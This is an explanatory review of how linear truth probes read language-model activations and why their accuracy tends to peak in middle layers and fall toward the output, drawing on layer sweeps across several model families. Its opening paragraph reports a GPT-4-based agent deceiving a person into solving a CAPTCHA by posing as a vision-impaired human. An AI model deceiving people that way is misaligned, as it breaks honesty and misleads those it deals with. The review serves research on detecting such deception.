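# The middle-layer peak in truth-probe accuracy and its decline toward the output

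## What a truth probe is and how layers are compared

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a text is true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Truth probes are appealing partly because a model's output can be a poor guide to what it represents internally. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case, documented by OpenAI, in which a GPT-4-based agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human. The agent's private scratchpad contained a line about not revealing that it was a robot. Truth probes are for cases where researchers have no such written evidence.

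A current model has dozens of layers, and a probe can use the activations from any of them. Probes are often most accurate some way before the last layer.

### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. An embedding step then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and a series of layers revises the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of a later one, and a feed-forward part, which works on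 each token's vector separately.

The layers never replace a vector outright. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. If h(ℓ) is a token's vector on entering layer ℓ, and F is whatever that layer computes, the next layer receives

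h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)).

The attention part of F also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which this shorthand leaves out. Because each layer adds to the stream, what it writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, such as neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. So a feature that shows up clearly at layer 15 may be gone by layer 30.

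The unembedding, a linear map applied after the last layer, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The main phase of training adjusts the whole network to improve these predictions, without using true/false labels.

For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It splits the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." into eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop. Saving the residual stream after every layer during one pass therefore produces 8 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, a little over a million.

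Truth-probe studies usually keep only a small part of this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses this sentence as an example and tests the instruction-tuned version of this model. It saves only the vector at the final full stop in each layer, which gives 32 vectors per sentence. This is called a last-token readout. Studies use the last token because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one can have gathered information from the entire sentence.

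Experiments support it too. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE, on "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then reran it many times, each time replacing the vector for one token at one layer with the matching vector from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and recorded how far the verdict moved towards TRUE. The verdict moved when they replaced vectors at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They took the vectors at the last word and full stop to hold the truth of the statement as a whole. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they found this pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. They also had a reason to prefer the full stop to the last word, because vectors at the last word sometimes varied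 mainly by which word it was, with all the statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

### Fitting the probe

Training a probe takes many sentences labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark built their cities dataset from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a country name such as "China" would not reveal whether a statement was true. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 sentences of this kind. They train on 70 per cent of them (1,116) and test on the other 478.

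Their probe is a logistic one. For a chosen layer it computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the sentence's full-stop vector at that layer, μ is the average of those vectors over the training set, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, giving one number, the score. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 about 0.12. Training starts from some arbitrary w and adjusts it, over 1,000 small steps, to push the true sentences towards 1 and the false ones towards 0. The w that comes out is the truth direction at that layer. Geometrically, the probe cuts the 4,096-dimensional space with a flat boundary at right angles to w and calls everything on one side true. This makes it a linear probe, and it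 is blind to any arrangement of true and false sentences that a flat boundary cannot separate.

The test set matters more here than in most uses of such a simple classifier, because the probe has 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training sentences. Some flat boundary will almost always separate the training sentences perfectly by label, even if the labels were assigned at random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence of anything, and only the score on the held-back sentences counts.

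Marks and Tegmark propose an alternative that needs no step-by-step fitting. Their mass-mean probe takes the average vector of the true statements, subtracts the average vector of the false ones, and uses the difference as w:

w = mean(true) − mean(false).

The mass-mean direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds on the same data. For example, if the sentences also vary in how famous the city is, and the model's direction for fame is not at right angles to its direction for truth, logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel the interference from fame. This improves classification, but the tilted direction is no longer the one the model uses for truth. The mass-mean direction does not tilt. When the test sentences come from the same dataset as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark add the tilt as a separate correction, p(true) = σ(w · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)), where w is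 the mass-mean direction and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together within each class. They prove that the corrected probe and logistic regression agree in the limit of unlimited data if the data are bell-shaped and the two classes have the same spread.

In their experiments on the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but shifting a model's activations along the mass-mean direction usually did more to flip its TRUE/FALSE answers. So two probes can have nearly the same test accuracy but different truth directions.

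### Scoring it

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test sentences that land on the right side of the boundary. On a balanced test set, guessing gets 50 per cent. Accuracy depends on where the boundary sits, so a probe that generally ranks true sentences above false ones can still have low accuracy if its boundary is in the wrong place. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

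An invented example shows how accuracy and AUROC differ. A probe gives three true sentences scores of 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and three false ones 0.1, −0.8 and −1.5. With the cut-off at zero, it gets one true and one false sentence wrong, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent. AUROC is based on comparing every true sentence with every false one. The true sentence has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is −0.3 against 0.1), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which can happen when it is trained on one kind of statement and tested on another.

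Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, here about 0.11. Error makes differences near the top of the AUROC scale easier to see. When AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.97, error rises from 0.01 to 0.03, so the probe misranks three times as many pairs of true and false statements.

### One probe for each layer

To compare layers, researchers repeat this single-layer procedure at each one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produces 32 sets of saved vectors, 32 averages μ and 32 separately trained weight vectors w, each with its own test score. Plotting the scores against layer number gives the layer profile.

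The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. They worked with image classifiers, where probe accuracy followed a very different pattern from the middle-layer peak discussed here. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. They attributed part of this to training, which rewards the network for making those categories easy to separate at its final layer. A language model's training doesn't reward it in a comparable way for separating true from false, so there is no strong reason to expect the same steady improvement.

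Each point on the accuracy profile comes from a separate probe. The layer-32 probe, for example, is trained from scratch on layer-32 vectors and can use any direction that works there, regardless of which direction the layer-15 probe uses. If the profile falls towards the end, then even a probe fitted to the last layer does worse than one fitted to a middle layer. Applying one trained probe to other layers is a separate experiment. It can fail because another layer encodes the same information along a different direction, which doesn't affect the profile.

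Three quantities describe a profile's shape. The peak layer is the layer where the probe performs best. Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the number of layers, so that models of different sizes can be compared. Layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, are both at relative depth 0.5. Late decline is the fall in performance from the peak layer to the last layer. If a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.99 at layer 14 and 0.95 at layer 32 (invented numbers), the peak would be at relative depth 0.44, the late decline would be 0.04, and the probe's error (1 − AUROC) would rise fivefold.

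Papers can number the layers of the same model differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B at 33 layers, presumably because it counts the embedding output as a layer. A difference of one shifts relative depth by at most about 0.03, which is too little to turn a middle-layer peak into a late one but enough for two papers on the same model to report different best layers. Near-ties between layers are a bigger problem, because the choice of a few hundred test sentences can then decide which layer scores highest. For example, Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect AUROC from layer 4 onwards on the simple city sentences.

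The logit lens, another layer-by-layer method, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, this gives the ranking of possible next tokens that the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Unlike a trained probe, the logit lens has no weights of its own to fit and uses no true/false labels.

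### Statement truth and answer correctness

Papers on "truthfulness" in language models measure two different things, statement truth and answer correctness. For statement truth, the model only reads text supplied by the researcher, as in the Paris example, and the label records whether the text is true. For answer correctness, the model writes an answer to the researcher's question, and the label records whether that answer is right.

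Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude output truth, which concerns whether a model's own answer is correct. Under their definition, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also exclude cases where a prompt tells the model to answer wrongly and it does so, because the model produces the false sentence by following instructions. Poulis and colleagues also distinguish input truth from output truth, and they classify a separate group of recent studies as work on output truth. A paper's choice between "truthfulness" and "correctness" doesn't show which kind it studies. Poulis and colleagues use the two words interchangeably because some of their statements are sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52.", but all of their statements are inputs that the model reads.

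A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." has the same label for every model, so a researcher can balance true and false statements in advance. An answer's label depends on the model that gave it, so the dataset may be unbalanced. If a model gets 90 per cent of questions right, a probe that always predicts "correct" is 90 per cent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. Studies of answers may also take activations from a different place, such as a token of the model's own answer or the end of the question, before any answer exists. Because of these differences, a peak at layer 14 in a study of statements would not contradict a peak at layer 20 in a study of answers, even on the same model.

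## The evidence that truth probes peak before the last layers

The first reports of a middle-layer peak came from researchers with other goals, such as building a lie detector or steering a model's answers. They tried several layers and kept whichever worked best. In 2026, researchers ran wider sweeps, training a separate probe at every layer of several models.

### The first reports

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested probes on true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. The probes were small nonlinear networks with three hidden layers, and they read the last token of each statement in OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B, which both have 32 layers. Each probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not score well by relying on patterns specific to its training topics. Average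 accuracy was highest at layer 20 in OPT, at about 71 per cent, and at layer 16 in LLaMA-2, at about 83 per cent. Azaria and Mitchell tested only layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last, so the true peak in LLaMA-2 may be earlier than layer 16.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, published the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The attention part of each layer in this model consists of 32 parallel units called heads. They trained a linear probe on the output of every head at the last token of the answer, 1,024 probes in all. The most accurate probe, trained on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3 per cent of the validation examples correctly.

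That figure is the highest of 1,024 scores on one validation set, so luck probably raised it somewhat. A head's output is also only one component's contribution to the residual stream, so a probe on the whole stream could do just as well at the end of the network even if a strong head is in the middle.

A third early result does concern whole layers. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (Tian Yu, Shaolei Zhang and Yang Feng, 2024) describes a method that checks text supplied to a model and hides the untrue parts before the model answers. The researchers compared probes on different layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. On TruthfulQA, the probes on layers 11 to 16 did best, a relative depth of 0.34 to 0.50.

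All three papers used models with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, and none was designed to measure the profile. They do not show whether the pattern holds in much smaller or much larger models.

### Seven sizes of one model family

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide the best evidence on model size. They wanted to predict how well a monitoring probe will work on a new model from the model's size and the number of labelled examples. They also had to find out which layer to read, so they measured every layer of seven models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

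Wu and Wei built their statements from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object. They chose 37 relations in which a subject nearly always has just one correct object, such as place of birth, and wrote one sentence template for each. To make a false statement, they replaced the object with one that is correct for a different subject. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false counterpart is identical except that it ends in "United States Marine Corps". They excluded facts in which the subject and the object share a word, because the overlap would hint at the answer. They split the data by relation, so the probe is tested on relations it did not see in training, such as people's spouses and the original languages of films.

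One leak remained in the relation "given name", where a classifier that sees a single sentence reaches an AUROC of 0.85 from spelling alone. For example, the spelling of Genichi Kawakami's name makes "Gen'ichi" a more likely given name than "Angelo". Wu and Wei kept these sentences in the test set.

The sentences are hard enough that even a probe on the 72B model, trained with a million labels, misranks more than 5% of pairs of true and false statements. This leaves room for a peak to show. A curve near the ceiling, like the one Poulis and colleagues found for simple city sentences, can't show much of one.

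For the layer sweep, Wu and Wei used 100,000 labels and a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights. They presented each statement as a user's message in a chat and, unusually, read the vector at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen2.5 this token is a line break after the header that opens the assistant's turn, a few tokens after the statement ends and just before a reply would begin. Marks and Tegmark instead read the full stop of the bare statement. The Qwen2.5 models in the sweep were base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as chat assistants.

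| Qwen2.5 size | Layers | Numbers per vector | Best layer | Relative depth | Late decline (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

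All seven curves have the same shape. At the first layer the probe does little better than guessing, with an error between 0.40 and 0.48. The error falls to its lowest point between 64 and 80 per cent of the way through the model, then rises again.

Neither overfitting nor sampling noise explains the decline. A probe can do badly if it has too many weights for its training data, but the 72B model's probe has 8,192 weights and 100,000 labels, about twelve per weight, and the 0.5B model's probe has more than a hundred per weight. The test set has 36,000 statements, so the sampling noise in an AUROC of 0.9 is about 0.002, assuming the statements are independent. They aren't quite independent, since they come in pairs and share a limited number of relations, but the smallest decline in the table is nine times that estimate.

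The late decline is generally smaller in larger models. On the 0.5B model, the last-layer probe misranks 84 more out of every 1,000 pairs of a true and a false statement than the best-layer probe does. On the 72B model, it misranks 18 more. The decline grows from 0.5B to 1.5B and again from 14B to 32B, but both increases are tiny compared with the overall reduction from 0.5B to 72B.

The number of layers doesn't account for this. The 72B model has 16 layers after its best one, twice as many as the 0.5B model, but its probe's decline over them is about a fifth as large. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and their best layers are the 18th and the 19th, yet the decline is 0.049 in the 7B model and 0.085 in the 1.5B model. The 14B and 32B models have different numbers of layers, 48 and 64, but vectors of the same length, and their declines are nearly equal. On these seven models the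 decline follows the length of the vectors more closely than the number of layers. That could be a coincidence, because vector length and total size rise almost together in this family.

Part of the trend may come from the scale on which one measures it. Probes on larger models make fewer errors at every depth worth reading, so there is less error for the last layer to add to. Wu and Wei found that the error of their last-token probe falls as a power of model size. With 100,000 labels the exponent is 0.27, or in symbols

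E ∝ N^(−0.27),

where E is the probe error and N the number of parameters. Each doubling of the model then cuts the error by about 17 per cent. The 72B model has about 147 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, and 147^(−0.27) is about 0.26, so the error falls to roughly a quarter of its starting value. The late decline falls from 0.084 to 0.018, which is roughly a fifth. The two shrink almost in step. If one asks how many more pairs the last layer gets wrong, large models have a much smaller decline. If one asks by what proportion the last layer's error exceeds the best layer's, the advantage of the large models nearly disappears.

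Wu and Wei ran the full sweep only on base models from one family, using one dataset and linear probes that each read a single layer. They also tried larger probe heads and a probe that reads every layer at once. Those experiments bear on whether the information is gone from the last layer or is only harder to read there.

### Forced answers in six models

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found a similar shape in other model families and with a different kind of text, though the peaks come earlier. He wrote 300 questions by hand, 100 each on financial compliance, medical protocols and transport regulation. Each has one right and one wrong answer, both a single token long. One describes a retired 68-year-old client with $500,000 in savings and offers a choice between high-yield bonds at 8 per cent and treasury bonds at 4 per cent. In 182 of the questions, a surface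 cue such as the higher return points towards the wrong answer, and only a rule from the field points towards the right one. In another 66 the cue and the rule agree, and the last 52 don't depend on specialist knowledge.

Marín ran each question through the model twice, once with the right answer attached and once with the wrong one, and saved the vector at the answer token after every layer. He calls this forced-completion probing because the model does not choose the answer. The labels therefore record whether the statement is true. At each layer, he trained a logistic probe to tell the two kinds of run apart. He scored it by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out once.

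| Model | Layers | Accuracy at peak | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy at last layer | Late decline (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 24 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

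In all six models, accuracy starts at chance, peaks between 0.21 and 0.52 of the way through the layers, and then falls by 0.07 to 0.12. These results are less certain than those for Qwen2.5 because each layer has only 600 vectors, two for each question, and each round of cross-validation trains on 480 of them. The probe has between 2,048 and 5,120 weights, several times the number of examples. The spread around each peak accuracy is 0.05 to 0.09, about as large as the late decline.

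Noise alone can also produce a late decline, because the decline is measured from the highest point on the curve and so can never be negative. If the true accuracy stayed level after its initial rise, noise would still make one layer score highest, and the last layer would nearly always score somewhat lower. This effect is negligible with 36,000 test statements, but with 600 vectors it could account for a fair part of a decline of 0.07.

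Noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If noise alone determined which layer scored highest, the top layers should be spread all the way to the output, but in Marín's six models they all lie in the first half of the network or just past it. The pattern is probably real, though the sizes of the declines are rough estimates.

Another of Marín's results fits the decline less well. When he trained and tested probes within a single one of the three fields, AUROC was near-perfect in all six models from the early middle layers onwards, which leaves little room for a late decline. The decline in his table is in accuracy, which also depends on where the cut-off is set.

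Marín's table shows no clear trend in the late decline with model size. In the Llama models the decline is 0.12 at 1B, 0.07 at 3B and 0.09 at 13B, and it is just as uneven across all six models. That doesn't contradict the trend in Qwen2.5, since noise of this size could easily hide a similar trend here. According to one of his figure captions, the peak moves deeper with size within the Llama family, but in the table its depth is 0.41, 0.45 and 0.35, so the largest model has the earliest peak of the three. The accuracy at the peak does rise with size in these models, from 0.74 to 0.78 to 0.85.

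A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, gave a flat line at 0.50. Marín left it out because its tokenizer split some answers into several pieces, so the vector he saved for them came from only a fragment of the answer. He thinks the tokenizer is the more plausible cause of the flat line, but he doesn't rule out that the model is too weak for the task. The Qwen2.5 sweep supports the tokenizer explanation, since its 1.5B model, from the next generation of the same family, has a clear peak at layer 18 of 28.

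### Four kinds of probe

Most of the evidence so far comes from logistic regression, so the peak could be a quirk of that method. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared four kinds of probe on four instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The probes were logistic regression; a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two classes; the mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark; and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network whose boundary can curve. They held back a fifth of the data for testing.

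Adarsh and colleagues report in their appendix that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for all models and datasets, but they write in the main text that accuracies "often" peak there, so there may be exceptions. Logistic regression and the support vector machine did best, ahead of the multilayer perceptron. Since the mass-mean probe needs no step-by-step fitting, the peak doesn't seem to depend on how a probe finds its weights.

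Their datasets are also less tidy than templated sentences. They include fact-checked political and scientific claims, claims about film plots, and claims about whether a legislative bill is relevant to a company. Each claim comes with a passage that bears on it, which the prompt can include or leave out.

Adarsh and colleagues' labels are harder to interpret. The prompt gives the model a claim, two choices in random order, and an instruction to support or refute the claim. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, and the label records whether the text the model is about to write will be true. In half of the cases, that text will be false because the prompt told the model to write something false. Marks and Tegmark excluded such cases from their definition of truth, and a probe here might succeed by detecting a clash between the instruction and what the model would otherwise have written.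 The study therefore provides better evidence that the peak persists when the probe changes than it does about statement truth in the strict sense.

The paper mainly studies the effect of the added passage. For each claim, Adarsh and colleagues subtracted the vector that precedes a false completion from the one that precedes a true completion. They called the difference the truth vector, computed it with and without the passage, and measured the angle between the two vectors. In the early layers the angle is close to 90 degrees, so they point in nearly unrelated directions. In Llama and Mistral the angle starts to drop around layer 9 and reaches its lowest point near layer 15, which for Llama is a relative depth of 0.47. In the two smaller models the drop starts at layers 14 to 16 and ends at layers 20 to 25.

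After that the angle stays level for most datasets, but in Llama, Mistral and Qwen it climbs again for political claims and for passages that contradict what the model learned in training. The angle gives some independent support for the rise in probe accuracy towards the middle layers, since a truth signal that hardly depends on the surrounding text should be easier for one probe to detect across many claims. It gives less support for the late decline, because on most datasets it barely changes in the later layers.

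A second measurement is less direct evidence for the peak than it seems. Adarsh and colleagues divided the squared length of the truth vector with the passage by its squared length without it. This ratio usually spikes in the middle layers and then settles at a lower value, and they conclude that the gap between true and false is widest at the spike. But the ratio compares two conditions at the same layer, so a spike at layer 17 means that the passage widens the gap by the largest factor there. The gap itself could still be larger at layer 30, both with and without the passage.

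### The same shape at different depths

Accuracy or AUROC rises from near chance, peaks before the last layer, and then falls. This happens in seven Qwen2.5 models, in six models from four other families and, at least mostly, in the four models of the context study. These results cover different texts, token positions and kinds of probe. The early reports also fit the pattern, although they are too coarse to show the fall in detail.

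The depth of the peak varies much more. It is at or before 0.52 in all of Marín's models and at 0.64 or later in all of Wu and Wei's. The gap appears even between models of similar size. LLaMA-2 13B peaks at 0.35 and Qwen2.5 14B at 0.65, while Llama 3.2 3B peaks at 0.45 and Qwen2.5 3B at 0.75. The choice of token might explain some of this. Marín probed the answer itself, where the model can register a mismatch as soon as the token arrives. Wu and Wei probed the line break at the end of a chat prompt, where the model has to collect the result from several tokens back, which may take extra layers. But the two studies also differ in model family, subject matter and amount of training data, and these results alone can't show which difference moved the peak.

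The declines are harder still to compare. Wu and Wei measured a fall of 0.018 to 0.085 in AUROC, while Marín measured a fall of 0.07 to 0.12 in accuracy, a different and much noisier measure. Only the Qwen2.5 sweep has enough data and a wide enough range of model sizes to show a trend, and no one has tested that trend with a comparable sweep of a second model family. Some researchers using other tasks and other ways of reading the activations have found the peak close to the output, or no late decline.

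## How the measured peak depends on the task and the method

In the sweeps by Marín and by Wu and Wei, the best layer was anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the way through the model. One could conclude that language models have no particular layer where truth is clearest, and that a reported peak depends on the statements, the token the probe reads, the label it learns to predict and the rule for picking the best layer. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the peak has moved or disappeared when researchers changed some of these things and kept the model fixed.

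### Statements that take more steps to check

Poulis and colleagues kept the measurement fixed and varied the statements across nine tasks, which take one to several steps to check. For each task, they trained a linear probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models. The table gives their results for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Example or description | Probe performance |
|---|---|---|
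| F0 | "The city of Paris is in France." | Near-perfect from layer 4 |
| F1 | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Near-perfect in early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two city facts joined by "and" | Near-perfect in early to middle layers |
| F3 | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Near-perfect in early to middle layers |
| F4 | The same kind of count over five cities | Improves late, to an AUROC of about 0.8 |
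| F5 | Counts for two countries over six cities | Improves late |
| A1 | "37 + 15 = 52." | Improves late, strong by layer 25 |
| A2 | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | Improves late, true and false still overlap at layer 25 |
| A3 | A sum with three operations | Improves late, true and false still overlap at layer 25 |

At layer 12, the probe for one-step sums (A1) has an AUROC of only about 0.65, while the probes for simple facts have been almost perfect for several layers. Poulis and colleagues cite other research that places arithmetic in the middle-to-late layers of language models. A probe can't detect that a sum is wrong before the model has worked out the right answer, so its AUROC can't rise until then.

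F3 behaves like the simple facts even though it looks like a counting task, because with two cities the model can check each one separately and never has to count. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, performance dropped, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, also report that probes succeed on simple tasks in shallow layers and usually need deeper layers for more complex ones. They call the depth at which a concept becomes available its "concept depth".

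Some of the differences between Poulis and colleagues' tasks might have other causes. They acknowledge that harder statements are also longer. The arithmetic probes had 700 training examples for 4,096 weights, fewer examples than the probes for the factual tasks had. But A1 also had 700 examples and did well by layer 25, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why A2 and A3 did badly.

Task difficulty doesn't explain why the peak differs between studies. Marín's questions about finance, medicine and transport require specialist rules, yet accuracy peaked earlier on them than on Wu and Wei's encyclopedia facts. Poulis and colleagues focus on when each task becomes separable and do not discuss a late decline. Their results show that the layer where accuracy rises depends on the task, and a later rise leaves fewer layers in which accuracy could decline.

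### High scores that come from matching names

A high score in an early layer can also be misleading. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city sentences (F0) and tested them on negated ones (F1) at the same layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on the negated sentences was about 0, so the probes ranked nearly all the false sentences above the true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences did well on both kinds.

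Their explanation uses two directions proposed in 2024 by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The polarity direction, t_P, separates them correctly when they are affirmative and the wrong way round when they are negated. Let a be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A statement's vector is then roughly

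h ≈ μ + a · t_G + a · p · t_P,

where μ is the average vector.

In the city sentences, the product a · p is 1 for "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and for "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). It is −1 for "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So on these sentences t_P tracks whether the city is in the named country, regardless of the word "not".

F0 contains only affirmative sentences, so p is always 1 and the two directions give the same verdict on every one. A probe trained on F0 has no way to tell them apart, and it will rely mostly on whichever is stronger at that layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the vectors each direction explains:

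| Layer | Polarity direction t_P | General truth direction t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the general and polarity directions are equally strong. By layer 16 the general direction is stronger and the polarity direction is fading. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers, not a general property of truth in language models.

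This changes what the layer profile shows. On F0 alone, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B seem to contain enough information for the probe by layer 4 (relative depth 0.13). If the probe also has to work on negated sentences, the useful layers start somewhere in the middle. Other datasets may have the same weakness. Wu and Wei made each false statement by swapping the object of a true one, so a probe that detects whether two names belong together would do well on their data too.

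The polarity effect explains why probe accuracy can be too high in early layers, but not why it declines near the output. If anything, the effect strengthens the case for middle layers over early ones.

### One model, four kinds of text

A replication gives the clearest example of a peak that moves with the text. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reran Azaria and Mitchell's lie-detector experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, training 20 probes for each of five layers. Their results on the original template statements nearly matched the original ones. Average accuracy on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.73 at the last layer.

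They also tested three other kinds of text. The first was a set of template statements with more plausible falsehoods. They used each model to score how predictable a statement's possible false versions were, then sampled from those that scored about the same as the true one. They also dropped facts that the model seemed not to have learned.

Another dataset contained 245 sentences that Azaria and Mitchell had produced by giving OPT-6.7B a true statement and having it write the next sentence. Three people had checked each one. The last dataset came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers.

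The table gives the accuracy of the probes on OPT-6.7B.

| Layer | Template statements | Plausible falsehoods | OPT's own sentences | Quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.558 | 0.555 |
| 20 | 0.711 | 0.640 | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| 24 | 0.693 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.583 |
| 28 | 0.662 | 0.581 | 0.641 | 0.575 |
| Last | 0.644 | 0.572 | 0.641 | 0.567 |

Plausible falsehoods lower the scores, but the peak stays at layer 20 and the scores still decline in the late layers. On sentences that OPT generated, the middle layers do worst and the last two do best. AUROC also rises, from 0.68 at layer 16 to 0.77 at the last layer, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the pattern. With 245 sentences, the sampling error of an AUROC this size is about 0.03, roughly a third of the gap. Azaria and Mitchell also report this rise, but from the same 245 sentences, so their result isn't independent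 evidence.

The quiz answers give an almost flat profile because the probes score barely above 0.5, the level of guessing, at every layer, which leaves little room for a peak. Probes on Llama-2-7B do similarly, with accuracy falling only from 0.59 at layer 16 to 0.56 at the last layer. Servedio and colleagues conclude that these probes are inadequate for judging a model's own output, but they deliberately kept the questions on which the model was least consistent, which are probably among the hardest cases for any probe.

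Changing the label can move the peak even when the model stays the same. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports probes for five targets in one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Probes for whether the model's answer is correct are most accurate in the middle of the network, but probes that tell refusals from wrong answers improve all the way to the deepest layer, where the AUROC is 0.94. A researcher who counted refusals as a kind of honesty could therefore report a peak at the output.

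For one of the other targets, whether answers to obscure questions are correct, the layers that score within one standard error of the best layer cover nearly the whole network, and the paper makes no claim about the depth of that peak. It also warns that comparing probes only with a rule that always guesses the more common label overstates the correctness signal, because features of the prompt alone account for part of the apparent signal.

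### Which token the probe reads

A probe that reads only the last token depends on information reaching that token, whereas a probe that reads the average over all tokens (mean pooling) can use information at whichever token it first appears. The accuracy of the two probes could well peak at different layers.

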